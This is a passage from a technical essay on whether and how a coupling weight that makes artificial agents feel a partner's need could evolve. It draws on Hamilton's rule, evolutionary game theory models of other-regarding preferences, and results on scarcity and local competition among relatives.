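For example, suppose a helper with a deficit of 0.3 can give a meal to a partner with a deficit of 0.8, at a cost to itself of 0.05 units of drive and a benefit to the partner of 0.15. With w = r = 0.5, it helps, because half of 0.15 is more than 0.05. If the partner is old and will turn each unit of relief into half as many offspring as the helper would, the benefit after discounting for both relatedness and age is only 0.0375, so helping fails Hamilton's rule. The agent still helps, because its drive doesn't depend on the partner's age.

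The problem remains even if the two agents are identical apart from hunger. Fitness would have to fall in a straight line as drive rises, so that a unit of relief was worth the same at every level of need. But starvation doesn't reduce fitness that evenly. In Yoshida and Man's grid, an agent dies when its energy is about 1 unit below the set point. A partner with a deficit of 0.98 has about seven steps to live, and a meal of 0.1 gives it another 33. If the drive is the squared deficit, the meal lowers it by 0.186, compared with 0.15 for a partner at 0.8 who is in no immediate danger. The dying partner therefore gets only about a quarter more relief from the meal, although the meal's value for survival might be many times greater. A coupled agent whose weight was right on average would then help dying partners too little and perhaps help merely hungry ones too much.

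If a designer defined drive as expected loss of fitness, k would be 1 for everyone, and setting w = r would give Hamilton's rule as long as payoffs were additive. The designer would need to know how every internal state affects future reproduction, which biologists struggle to measure even after the fact. In the homeostatic experiments, there is no conversion rate from drive to fitness yet, because none of the agents reproduce.

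### Real stakes and felt stakes

There is another way for helping to pay, and it does not involve shared types. A helper may simply be better off when the recipient is. Let the stake, s, be the amount by which the helper's own fitness rises for each unit that the recipient gains. If a gain of b to the recipient brings the helper s·b in return, helping pays when

sb > c

Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, study a broader version of this idea, drawing partly on a stakeholder model that G. Roberts published in 2005. They define fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. This includes kinship, which s leaves out. Their examples include parents who share offspring and soldiers who protect each other in battle. Among Maasai herders, osotua partners give each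 other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment, which makes both herds more likely to survive.

Hamilton's rule still holds when the helper has a stake in the recipient. In the regression form of the rule, c is the gene's net effect on its carrier, so a stake reduces it. Writing c for the effect without the stake, and ignoring knock-on effects, the condition becomes rb > c − sb, which is sb > c when r = 0. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the regression form also covers cases where r is zero. Helping that relies on relatedness collapses if carriers stop meeting each other, whereas helping that relies on a stake can survive among strangers of any type, provided that what happens to them still affects the helper.

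An agent has a stake in its partner if what happens to the partner affects the agent's own fitness. Coupling makes the agent's drive go up when its partner goes hungry, which can happen even if the agent's fitness is unaffected. Aktipis and colleagues make a similar distinction for humans between interdependence and people's perception of it, which they warn can be wrong. In their view, false cues, such as a recruiter's use of words like "brother" or a shared extreme ritual, may lead people into self-sacrifice as drastic as suicide bombing.

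Sanyal's corridor task is a clear case of a stake that is only felt, because nothing that happens to the partner affects the helper's energy or survival. If energy stood for fitness, s would be zero, and c would be positive because helping uses energy.

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task is different, because an episode ended when either agent failed. The possessor's survival therefore depended on its partner's, whatever its coupling weight, but only the coupled possessors acted on this real stake. If the number of steps survived counted as fitness, selection in this environment could favour coupling even at r = 0, because the felt stake made agents respond to a real one that they otherwise ignored. (Yoshida and Man do not draw this conclusion, and they did not run selection.)

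A stake that exists only because of the coupling weight can lead an agent to help, but it does not make selection favor the weight. Suppose a partner's hunger disturbed a coupled agent so much that it foraged badly. Feeding the partner would then improve the helper's own survival. But a selfish variant would not be disturbed in the first place, and it would also keep its food. For a stake to protect the weight, it must also apply to agents that lack the weight, as the shared ending of the episode did.

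### When a designer chooses the relatedness

Engineers sometimes use Hamilton's rule without any evolution. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to simulated robots that travel to assigned points and push away from each other when they get close. They replace fitness with productivity, meaning progress towards the assigned point, and define relatedness as a ratio of importance:

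r = importance of the other robot's task / importance of one's own task

The designer sets both importance values. Unlike the relatedness of clones or siblings, the ratio of these values can be greater than 1, and it differs by direction. In one simulation with eight robots, a blue robot has an importance of 1,000,000, an orange one has 1,000, and the rest have 1. An ordinary robot's relatedness to the blue one is therefore a million, while the blue robot's relatedness to it is one millionth. The others change course to keep out of the blue robot's way. When two equally important robots need to swap places, the rule gets them past each other where they would otherwise deadlock. If one is less important, it backs up and takes the longer detour.

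Butler and Egerstedt also had to put cost and benefit in the same units. They first measured the cost c to a robot by its velocity, but a robot affects its neighbour's velocity only through its position, so the benefit b appeared one step later, as a change in velocity. They solved this by measuring both at the later step, which puts b and c on the same scale. An agent with a curved drive and an arbitrary weight does not put them on a common scale of fitness.

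Their ratio acts as a coupling weight, setting how much a robot will give up for another. It does not measure whether robots that follow the rule tend to meet each other. It does not measure a stake either, since the blue robot's arrival does nothing for the robots that made way. Butler and Egerstedt prove that if every robot obeys the rule, and any robot that affects another is also affected by it, then a measure of the group's total progress, weighted by importance, keeps meeting its target. In the proof, each robot's sacrifice cancels against a neighbour's gain. A robot that ignored the rule would break that cancellation and would reach its destination sooner whenever the others still made way for it.

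## Which coupling weight selection favours

If agents inherit their coupling weights instead of getting them from a designer, and more successful agents leave more copies, either lower or higher weights could spread. Economists and biologists have worked out where such a process stops, though they were studying people, firms and animals rather than homeostatic agents. The end point depends on who meets whom and on whether partners react to each other's weights.

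### Acting on one payoff, reproducing by another

Economists call their method the indirect evolutionary approach. It has two levels. At the first, each agent chooses how much effort to put in so as to maximize

π(x, y) + w·π(y, x)

where x is its own effort, y is its partner's, and π(x, y) is the payoff, in fitness, to an agent that puts in x while its partner puts in y. The two agents settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts from which neither can do better by its own standard if it alone changes. At the second level, selection counts only π(x, y). The satisfaction that an agent takes in its partner's success adds nothing to its number of offspring.

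A weight therefore affects fitness only by changing what the two agents do. An agent loses fitness if it departs from its own best effort while its partner's effort stays the same. So when partners meet at random, a positive weight can increase an agent's fitness only if it leads the partner to act differently.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to homeostatic agents. Both levels use fitness, so the results apply directly to a weight on drive only if a unit of relief is worth the same fitness to both agents. The method also assumes that an agent with w = 0 pursues its own fitness perfectly. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessors did not, and coupling might raise the fitness of such agents by making them act on a stake they would otherwise miss, a possibility these models exclude.

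### When no small change in the weight pays

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton’s rules*, combine the two levels with assortment. Nearly everyone in their population has the weight w, and a few mutants have a slightly different weight, w′. The assortment σ is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant, minus the chance that an ordinary agent does. When mutants are very rare, the second chance is close to zero, so σ is simply a mutant's chance of meeting its own kind. It is 0 under random matching and 1/2 between full siblings. (In a finite population, random matching makes σ slightly negative, because an agent cannot meet itself.)

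Let f(w′, w) be the payoff to an agent with weight w′ once it and a partner with weight w have settled on their efforts. A rare mutant's average fitness is then

(1 − σ)·f(w′, w) + σ·f(w′, w′)

The common weight w resists small changes if this expression is highest when w′ = w. Its slope there must be zero, which gives what Alger and Weibull, in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton’s Rule*, call the no-drift condition:

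f₁ + σ·f₂ = 0

Here f₁ is the effect on an agent's payoff of a small rise in its own weight, and f₂ is the effect of a small rise in its partner's. The condition is Hamilton's rule at equality, with the weight as the trait, −f₁ as the cost and f₂ as the benefit. Mutants with weights on either side of w must also do worse, because the slope is zero at a minimum too.

If agents inherit their effort instead of a coupling weight, the same reasoning gives π₁ + σπ₂ = 0, where σ is relatedness and π₁ and π₂ are the marginal effects on an agent's payoff of its own effort and its partner's. Two agents with a coupling weight of σ would stop raising their efforts at the same point. Selection on effort therefore produces agents that behave as if they had a coupling weight equal to relatedness.

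Here, w and relatedness are about as similar as they get. The similarity can fail when agents inherit the weight itself and partners react to it.

### How the partner's reaction moves the stable weight

Coupling is visible if partners can tell an agent's weight before they act, and hidden if they cannot. Alger and Weibull assume in their 2012 model that coupling is visible.

The effect of visibility can be worked out with one more number, ρ, the amount by which a partner changes its effort when an agent raises its own by one unit. (What follows is a shortcut to Alger and Weibull's result, not their own derivation.) Suppose that a mutant's higher weight leads it to put in one extra unit of effort. An ordinary partner responds with ρ units, so the mutant's payoff changes by π₁ + ρπ₂. If the partner is also a mutant, it puts in an extra unit of its own, and the first mutant responds to that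 with a further ρ. This adds π₂ + ρπ₁, and it happens with probability σ. At the stable weight the total is zero:

π₁ + ρπ₂ + σ(π₂ + ρπ₁) = 0

Agents with weight w stop raising their effort when π₁ = −wπ₂. Putting that into the equation gives

w = (σ + ρ) / (1 + σρ)

The stable weight equals σ if partners do not react (ρ = 0), is higher if they react in the same direction, and is lower if they react in the opposite direction. For siblings, a reaction of a quarter of a unit raises the stable weight from 0.5 to about 0.67 if it is in the same direction, or lowers it to about 0.29 if it is in the opposite direction.

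The direction of selection depends on how the two efforts combine. Efforts are independent when neither changes the benefit of an extra unit of the other. For example, if two siblings bring each other food and the benefits add, neither has a reason to change its own giving when the other gives more. A sibling with a weight above σ then loses more than it gains, and Hamilton's rule gives the right weight.

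Efforts are strategic substitutes when more effort from one party makes the other's effort less worthwhile. For example, when two agents bring food to the same injured third agent, each meal makes the next less valuable because the patient is less hungry. If one helper visibly cares more, the other can do less. The helper that cares more spends effort on the extra meals and also loses part of what its partner would have contributed, so selection favours a weight below σ. With random matching, this means a weight below zero.

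For strategic complements, the stable weight lies above σ instead. Driving off a predator, for example, is dangerous for one animal and much more effective for two, so an agent that is sure to join in makes it worthwhile for its partner to join in as well. The partner's extra effort makes up for part of what the agent loses by caring. Alger and Weibull conclude that in social dilemmas there will be less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts when efforts are substitutes, and more when they are complements.

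The result is local because it compares a weight only with nearby weights. It also requires each pair of weights to lead to a single equilibrium, so it doesn't cover cases where partners could settle into any of several habits.

### A worked example

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, had already found that the outcome depends on whether efforts are complements or substitutes. In the version that they published in 1998, two randomly matched players choose efforts x and y, and the first receives

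x(m + k·y − x)

Each unit of a player's effort adds m to that player's payoff, plus k for every unit of effort the partner puts in, and a total effort of x subtracts x². The efforts are complements that benefit the other player when k is between 0 and 1, and substitutes that harm the other player when k is between −1 and 0. The payoffs can also describe two firms, which choose prices when k is positive and quantities when it is negative.

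An agent with weight w does best by choosing x = (m + (1 + w)·k·y)/2. When its partner puts in one more unit, it therefore changes its own effort by ρ = (1 + w)·k/2. Matching is random, so σ is zero and the stable weight equals ρ. Solving w = (1 + w)·k/2 gives

w = k / (2 − k)

For k = 0.5 the stable weight is 1/3, and for k = −0.5 it is −0.2. An agent with a negative weight is spiteful, meaning it will accept a loss to make its partner worse off.

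Bester and Güth's result differs from this formula when k is negative. As 鵜野 explains in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of their 1998 paper, they place a share α of preference on one's own payoff and 1 − α on the partner's. For positive k, the stable α is (2 − k)/2, which is equivalent to w = k/(2 − k). But they consider only values of α between 1/2 and 1, which rules out spite, so for negative k they find that selfishness is stable. Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to spite in 2000, according to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

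The payoffs for m = 3 show why these weights last (the calculations are new):

| | k = 0.5, stable w = 1/3 | k = −0.5, stable w = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two selfish agents | 4.000 | 1.440 |
| Each of two agents with the stable weight | 4.219 | 1.406 |
| A selfish agent whose partner has the stable weight | 4.184 | 1.402 |
| An agent with the stable weight whose partner is selfish | 4.017 | 1.446 |
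| Each agent, if both chose what is best for the pair | 4.500 | 1.500 |

With complements, a selfish agent that meets a coupled one earns 4.184, more than its partner's 4.017. But in a large population where nearly everyone is coupled, most coupled agents meet each other and earn 4.219. The selfish agent earns less than that because its partner sees that it is selfish and puts in less effort. It therefore leaves fewer offspring than average, and the selfish variant disappears. Coupled agents can also invade a selfish population, because they earn 4.017 when they meet selfish agents, slightly more than the 4 that selfish agents earn with each other.

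A weight above 1/3 would not last. An agent with w = 1 would draw still more effort from its partner, but it would lose so much in the process that it would earn only 4.05 among agents with weights of 1/3. The stable weight is therefore lower than the weight that would be best for the pair.

With substitutes, spite also succeeds by changing the partner's behaviour. A visibly spiteful agent puts in more effort, and its selfish partner responds by reducing its own effort, which was harming the spiteful agent. The spiteful agent earns 1.446, compared with 1.440 for each agent in a selfish pair. Once everyone is spiteful, no partner reduces its effort enough to offset the extra effort, so selection leaves all agents earning 1.406, less than if they were all selfish.

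If the players are siblings instead of strangers, the no-drift condition for the same game gives a stable weight of about 0.77 for k = 0.5 and 0.23 for k = −0.5, on either side of Hamilton's 0.5.

### Motives that respond to being helped

An agent's reaction to its partner can come from its own motivation as well as from the payoffs. Akçay, in *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses*, explains this with a model from a 2009 paper written with Jeremy Van Cleve and others. Two capuchin monkeys have different foods and can donate some to each other. A monkey that donates a₁ and receives a₂ has a payoff of √a₂ − a₁². Each monkey adjusts its donation a little at a time, in whichever direction increases its sense of reward. That reward is

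u₁·u₂^β

where u₁ is its own payoff, u₂ is its partner's, and β is the heritable trait. A monkey with β = 0 is selfish and donates nothing.

The stable value of β is about 0.32, although the monkeys are unrelated and meet at random. Alger and Weibull's result would suggest a stable weight of zero, because the two donations affect payoffs independently and the monkeys are strangers. The stable weight is positive here because, with the multiplication, a monkey weights its partner's payoff by β·u₁/u₂ at any moment, so it cares more about its partner when it is doing well itself. A monkey that receives more food therefore gives more, which makes ρ positive even though the payoffs alone would make it zero.

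A homeostatic agent with a curved drive might react in a similar way, though neither Akçay nor Yoshida and Man make the connection. With w = 0.5, a squared drive and meals of 0.1, an agent passes food when its own deficit is below 0.025 plus half its partner's. Suppose an agent has a deficit of 0.16 and its partner, with the same weight, has a deficit of 0.1. Without help, the agent would eat the next meal it found. But if the partner finds food first, it gives the meal to the agent. The agent's deficit then falls to 0.06, so it gives its next meal to the partner. The agent doesn't need to remember the favour or even know who fed it. An uncoupled agent would eat that meal whether or not it had been fed, so only coupled partners would tend to return help.

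It is unknown whether enough would come back to sustain a weight of 0.5. That would depend on how often the two agents swap the roles of giver and receiver. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task they never swap, so ρ is zero.

β need not be directly visible, since the monkeys react to donations without needing to know it. If partners interact long enough to adjust to what the other does, they can reach the same equilibrium as agents that could read each other's weights from the start.

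In Akçay's model, too, complementarity raises the stable level of regard for others. If growth requires both apples and carrots, a monkey with more apples benefits more from each carrot. Akçay adds that this regard is not altruism in the evolutionary sense. A monkey with a lower β would get a lower payoff, so West and colleagues would class the donations as mutual benefit.

Akçay finds that relatedness and responsiveness play symmetric roles in the condition for more giving to evolve, in groups as well as pairs. The formula for pairs is also symmetric, because exchanging σ and ρ leaves it unchanged. Either one alone can raise the stable weight to 1, where agents do what is best for the pair. Moderate values of both bring it close to 1, for example to 0.8 when σ and ρ are each 0.5. A biologist who measured only relatedness in such a population would find agents far more generous than Hamilton's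 rule seems to allow.

### Agents that do not react

All of these results require partners that adjust their effort in response to what the other agent cares about. Most models of this kind leave out agents that commit to a fixed effort regardless of their partner's preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* includes such agents and finds that there is no longer a unique stable weight.

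The example with k = 0.5 and m = 3 shows why. In a population with w = 1/3, every agent puts in an effort of 2.25. A committed agent could choose any effort, but its best choice against these partners is also 2.25, so it ties with them and selection does not remove it. Suppose instead that everyone is committed to an effort of 2, the selfish equilibrium. A coupled agent's weight no longer raises its partner's effort, so the agent gets nothing back for its own extra effort and earns 3.97 while the others earn 4. Selfish behaviour is therefore stable against coupled mutants again.

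The paper proves a version of this for a broad class of symmetric two-player games. Several strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that rare alternatives can do as well but no better, and none is strictly evolutionarily stable. Selection does not drive out coupled agents, but their weight no longer has the evolutionary stability it had in Bester and Güth's result.

The reply in the same paper is that running a strategy uses resources. In a single game, this further disadvantages coupling. Working out a best response presumably takes more thinking than always putting in the same effort, so committed agents beat coupled ones that behave identically. In the example, agents fixed at 2.25 would take over, then lose out to agents fixed at slightly less, and so on until everyone was at 2. When the resources used for thinking are counted, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to play the selfish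 equilibrium without thinking.

But agents usually face many kinds of situations. A committed agent needs a separate number for each game, whereas an agent that maximizes its own payoff plus w times its partner's can use the same w in every game. In the paper's simulations, once the penalty on game-specific numbers was large enough, the population converged on agents with a single non-zero weight. How altruistic or spiteful they became depended on the mix of games.

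For example, suppose agents play a game with k = 0.5 half the time and one with k = −0.5 the other half, with m = 3 in both, and must use one visible weight for both. The stable weight is then about 0.15, a compromise between the 0.33 that would be stable in the first game alone and the −0.2 that would be stable in the second. It is positive because efforts and payoffs are larger in the game with complements (k = 0.5), so that game has more influence on selection.

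This is a reasonable defence of coupling as a general-purpose trait, and a homeostatic agent's weight is as economical as the defence requires, since one number covers every situation in which the agent can register its partner's need. But the defence depends on a cost that nobody has measured, and the supporting evidence is numerical and comes from one family of games. Registering another agent's state also has costs, which could cancel coupling's advantage.

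Complexity costs also help answer a different objection, known as the secret handshake. Two agents with w = 1/3 earn 4.219 each when they could have earned 4.5. A mutant could copy these agents' behaviour when it meets them, but recognize other mutants and cooperate fully with them. It would never do worse than the coupled agents and would sometimes do better. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) used this argument to show that if preferences are visible and any preferences can arise, a population that wastes possible gains is never stable. But a strategy that can mimic, recognize and cooperate is more complicated than one that just plays the selfish equilibrium, and its extra payoff may not exceed the added complexity cost.

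### Hidden weights

An agent's weight can't influence its partner if the weight is hidden and the partner has no chance to adjust to the agent's behaviour. In the population with w = 1/3, a hidden selfish agent puts in about 2.06 while its partner puts in the usual 2.25. The selfish agent earns 4.254, more than the 4.219 that coupled agents earn together. When its selfishness was visible, its partner cut back from 2.25 to 2.18, and this small cut alone protected the coupled population, by reducing the selfish agent's earnings to 4.184.

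With random matching, selection lowers a hidden weight until agents behave selfishly. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, credit this result to Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. Ok and Vega-Redondo studied finite populations in which more than two agents may interact and each chooses from a continuous range of actions. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied pairs in an infinite population, where players could randomize over a finite list of actions. The agreement between such different models suggests that the result does not depend on the details of either.

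Selection removes a coupling weight only to the extent that the weight changes behaviour. In Yoshida and Man's High/Low task, a possessor following the one-step rule never passes food if its weight is below 0.1. Selection in that task could not favour a weight of zero over one of 0.05, so small weights could persist and might matter later if the environment changed.

Agents may also disguise their weights, which is a problem for the assumption that weights are visible. An agent would often gain by appearing more generous than it is, because its partners would then put in more effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk paper calls visible preferences a substantial assumption for this reason, but supports it by citing work in which players who meet repeatedly come to hold accurate beliefs about each other.

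### Assortment without visibility

Assortment can keep a coupling weight stable even when partners can't detect it. A rare mutant still can't influence an ordinary partner, but with probability σ its partner is also a mutant and behaves the same way. Setting ρ to zero in the earlier formula gives w = σ, so a weight of 1/2 is stable among siblings.

Alger and Weibull reach a more surprising conclusion when they allow almost any preferences to arise, and not only weighted sums of two payoffs. The preferences that come out as stable are

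(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

They call an agent with these preferences *homo moralis*, and κ its degree of morality. The second term in the formula is the payoff the agent itself would get if its partner did the same as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's principle of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The partner's payoff does not appear in the formula.

The stable degree of morality, κ, equals σ. A mutant that puts in x among residents that put in y meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and a copy of itself with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)·π(x, y) + σ·π(x, x). Residents with κ = σ choose the amount that maximizes this payoff, so no mutant can do better by putting in a different amount.

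For small adjustments of effort, a moral agent and a coupled one with the same weight behave alike, since both stop at π₁ + σπ₂ = 0. They can differ when agents have to coordinate. In an invented example, two agents each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone currently chooses B. A coupled agent stays with B whatever its positive weight, because switching alone would leave both agents with nothing. A moral agent compares a payoff of 1 from B with 2κ from A, so it switches if κ is more than 1/2, even though both agents then get nothing unless its partner switches too.

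Alger and Weibull's theorem suggests that when moral and coupled agents behave differently, the moral ones should win. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) disputes this, using a game in which two agents contribute to a shared good and, in the extreme case, only the larger contribution counts. When the game has an equilibrium in which both agents do the same thing, moral agents and altruists both contribute 1 + σ. Other versions have no such equilibrium. Alger and Weibull's definition requires the stable type to do better in every equilibrium, so if there are none, moral agents meet it automatically.

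Akdeniz and colleagues then repair the definition by letting agents randomize or take different roles. There are two ways to do this. Under the first, moral agents can behave quite differently from altruists, but whenever their behaviour differs, altruists can invade. Under the second, moral agents resist invasion, but any equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists.

The converse of that last result does not hold. Altruists may have further equilibria that moral agents would leave, as in the coordination example. If σ is 0.6 and a population of altruists is stuck on B, a rare moral mutant switches to A, meets other moral agents 60 percent of the time, and averages 1.2, while the altruists average 1. So moral agents may be better at escaping a bad convention, even if the objection is right about shared goods. In the ordinary case, where agents help a little more or a little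 less, the weight is σ on either account.

A weight can resist every nearby mutant and still not be reached, because populations close to it evolve away. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, check κ for both stability and reachability. They model a population of many two-member groups, where neighbours are related because some offspring stay in the group where they were born. When types are hidden, κ tends to evolve towards the relatedness between neighbours. When types are visible, the value it evolves to also depends on the interaction and on how offspring disperse and survive.

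In another version of the model, agents can both recognize types and adjust κ to each partner. They then evolve to be fully moral towards their own type. Towards other types, they use the κ that would be stable among unrelated strangers whose types are visible. When agents had a single κ for everyone, it had to be an average of these two values.

All these models treat the matching process as fixed. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets agents leave their partners for better ones, and finds that neither w = 0 nor w = 1 wins in every game. Selfish agents can get stuck in an equilibrium that wastes possible gains, even when they can choose whom to play with. Agents with weights between 0 and 1 can get stuck in the same way.

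## Whether helping survives scarcity

The models that yield a stable coupling weight assume that payoffs stay constant across generations and that an extra survivor does not crowd out a relative. Scarcity can make both assumptions false, and its effect depends on what is scarce. A helper that is short of food has more to lose by giving a meal away. If agents that help one another also compete for a fixed supply, the advantage of helping relatives can disappear even when the helper gives up little. But if the supply varies from year to year, helping can spread where Hamilton's rule, applied to average numbers of offspring, predicts that it won't.

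### When the helper is short too

Sanyal also varied hardship in the corridor task, where the possessor can carry food to a distant partner. The sweep combined five coupling weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with three metabolic loads. The load sets how much energy an agent uses by existing and moving, and how much it gets from food. At low load, agents with a weight of 0.25 or more helped. At medium and high load, no agents helped at any weight.

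Sanyal scored each run by the energy of whichever agent had less, as a fraction of the set point and averaged over the episode. Even at low load, this score did not rise steadily with the weight, and the helper's energy loss, measured from its starting level to its lowest point, rose sharply at w = 1. At medium and high load, the score stayed near 0.038 and 0.024 respectively, so the worse-off agent had almost no energy for most of the episode.

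Sanyal calls the result a feasibility boundary, which suggests that the agents would have helped if they could, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they would have. A heavier load does not lengthen the corridor, so a trip that took nine steps at low load would still fit into an episode of 18, provided that the agents' energy lasted. But the planner looks only ten steps ahead. When the agent sets out, a delivery at step 9 falls near the end of its plan, so the partner's relief counts only briefly, while the energy used in walking counts from the first step. At a heavier load, eating might therefore score better than delivering, and the agent would then lack the motive to help even if it were able to.

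A weight above 1 might restore helping if motive was the obstacle, but no weight can make an agent deliver food that it lacks the energy to carry. Sanyal did not test weights above 1 at these loads. A more direct check would be to script the delivery by hand at medium load and see whether the partner ends with more energy than it started with.

A general shortage can weaken the motive to help even when helping is still possible. With Yoshida and Man's squared drive and meals of 0.1, a helper with a deficit of 0.2 feeds a partner with a deficit of 0.5 if its weight w is above 1/3. If a shortage adds 0.15 to both deficits, both agents need food more, and the required weight rises to 1/2. It climbs towards 1 as the shortage deepens. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore stops helping, even though its partner is still hungrier, while an agent with w = 1 continues to help.

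Sharing the help among several donors can reduce the risk to each during scarcity. *Survival cost sharing among altruistic full siblings in Mendelian population* models siblings who feed a starving brother or sister. A lone donor lowers its own chance of survival by c, while n donors each lower theirs by c/n, and the recipient gains b either way.

Some kinds of scarcity reduce the cost of helping. *Climate, cooperation and social evolution* (Shen and Rubenstein, 2025) reviews cooperative breeding, in which more than two animals care for the young. Seychelles warblers began to help at the nest only when there were too many birds for the available territories. A bird with nowhere to breed gives up few offspring by helping its parents, so c is small. The review also cites an experiment by Komdeur as evidence that warblers leave to claim good territory when it opens up elsewhere.

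### Competing for the same fixed supply

Crowding can also prevent help from increasing the number of copies of a gene, even when the helper gives up little. The offspring that a helper saves need food and somewhere to breed, and they may take these from the helper's other relatives.

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how much this matters when offspring tend to stay near their birthplace. In the simplest version, asexual females breed on patches, with N females on each. A helper loses c offspring and adds b offspring in total, spread evenly over the females on its patch, itself included. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays with probability z or moves to a distant patch where she has no relatives, and the females on each patch compete for its N breeding places. Helping spreads if

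rb − c − z²r(b − c) > 0

Here r is the relatedness between a female and a random offspring born on her patch, counting her own. The last term is the deduction for crowding. Each of the b − c extra offspring stays with probability z and, if it stays, displaces a competitor. That competitor was born on the patch with probability z, in which case its relatedness to the helper is r.

Low dispersal keeps relatives together, which raises r, but it also raises z². To compare the effects, Taylor calculates r from the life cycle. Two random offspring on a patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise, both their mothers were born there with probability z², and the offspring are then related by r on average. This gives

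r = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)·z²r

Substituting this r into the condition for helping cancels both r and z, leaving b/N > c. The helper's own share of the benefit must exceed the cost of helping, so the act is mutual benefit rather than altruism. Selection acts as if the neighbours were unrelated, no matter how rarely their offspring leave.

West, Pen and Griffin (2002), in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, describe such cases by the scale of competition, a, the share of competition that takes place among those who help one another. Levin and West (2017), in *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, use the same quantity to ask why early self-copying molecules would have helped to copy others. In their model, helping can evolve only if

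rb − c − a·r(b − c) > 0

With r = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, the left side is 1.5 − 1 − a, so helping is favoured only if a is below 0.5. Full siblings that would help one another under the plain rule should stop once half of their competition is with each other. When a = 1, the left side becomes −c(1 − r), which is negative unless everyone is a clone. Because b cancels out, a larger benefit cannot change this.

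Taylor's condition is the same inequality with a = z² (a comparison made here, which neither paper draws). In Taylor's model, nothing can raise relatedness by keeping offspring at home without also making competition more local. For patches of four females, with b = 3 and c = 1, the two rise together as follows:

| Chance that a daughter stays | r | a | Helping needs a below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
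| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Relatedness almost doubles between the first row and the last, and helping still fails in every row.

The males of many fig wasp species come close to the case a = 1, because they mate only inside the fruit where they develop. In some species they have huge mandibles and fight to the death. The number of females that lay eggs in a fruit varies between species, and so does the relatedness of the males. If relatedness restrained fighting, closely related males should injure each other less, but West, Pen and Griffin report no significant relationship between relatedness and injury. This is the expected result if any mating a spared brother gains comes at the expense of another, equally related male.

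A missing correlation is weak evidence by itself. West, Pen and Griffin find better support in the proportion of offspring that are sons. When brothers compete only with each other for mates, extra sons add little, and selection favours having more daughters. This bias is weaker in species where some males leave to mate elsewhere, as expected if it depends on the share of competition that is local.

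The cancellation in Taylor's model depends on when help occurs. Suppose that each of four females on a patch has ten offspring, and that these offspring help one another just before they disperse. The threshold is still b/N > c, but the benefit now goes to 40 individuals instead of four. If c = 1 and b = 5, a helper gives up one unit and gets back only 0.125, but the trait still spreads because the extra survivors soon disperse. Taylor concludes that altruism is most likely to evolve when help occurs just before a population mixes.

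This result also depends on a fixed rate of dispersal. In *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, individuals leave crowded patches more readily, so some of the extra survivors produced by helping move away instead of displacing relatives. Some die on the way, but the deduction for local competition is smaller, and staying near kin can favour altruism under these conditions. Patches may also differ in food. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* bases the deduction for each kind of patch on the chance that an offspring born there stays and wins a breeding place. The same act of helping could therefore be favoured on one patch but not on another.

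### Coupled agents under a cap

None of these models contains a coupling weight, so we can only infer how they apply to coupled agents. In another paper from the same year, Taylor (1992) points out that in 1964 Hamilton had already described something close to a capped supply. An altruistic gene spreads more slowly if the population consists of standard-sized groups, each with a fixed pool of reproductive potential.

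Suppose a developer runs agents in groups of eight, gives every group the same amount of computing time, and copies the best four agents from each group. All competition is then within groups, so a = 1. An agent that passes computing time to a neighbour helps a direct rival for one of the four places. Selection would lower the coupling weight even among close relatives, as long as some variation remained. If the developer instead copied the best half of the whole population, most of an agent's rivals would be in other groups, and a would be close to zero. Waibel and colleagues' robots competed across 200 groups, which may be one reason the plain rule rb > c predicted their behaviour so well.

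A cap on food may have a different effect from a cap on copies. In Sanyal's one-step task, the two agents end with the same total energy whether the possessor eats the food or passes it. Passing could still add more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the possessor's, since a meal may save a starving agent but make little difference to a full one.

However, a rescued agent keeps eating. If four agents share four meals a day and one dies, each of the others can have an extra third of a meal. An agent that saves the fourth gives up this gain for itself and the other two. A coupled agent considers this loss only if it plans that far ahead, and considers the others' share of it only if it is coupled to them. An agent coupled to a single partner would rescue that partner without considering that the rescue leaves less food for the others.

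Shen and Rubenstein describe a similar problem in animal groups. Some groups benefit mainly from holding a good territory whose resources they cannot increase. A newcomer then lowers the direct fitness of the existing members, who should accept it only if it is a relative, and sometimes not even then. Other groups benefit from working together, for example by hunting or driving off predators. A newcomer that raises everyone's output is worth accepting even if it is a stranger, because the existing members benefit too. A cap on what the group can obtain removes much of this benefit.

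Besides removing the advantage of helping, local competition may favour harming. *Spite and the scale of competition* argues that harmful behaviour can evolve under less restrictive conditions than biologists had assumed, and that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition. A capped supply might therefore favour negative coupling weights, since harming one competitor leaves more for the rest.

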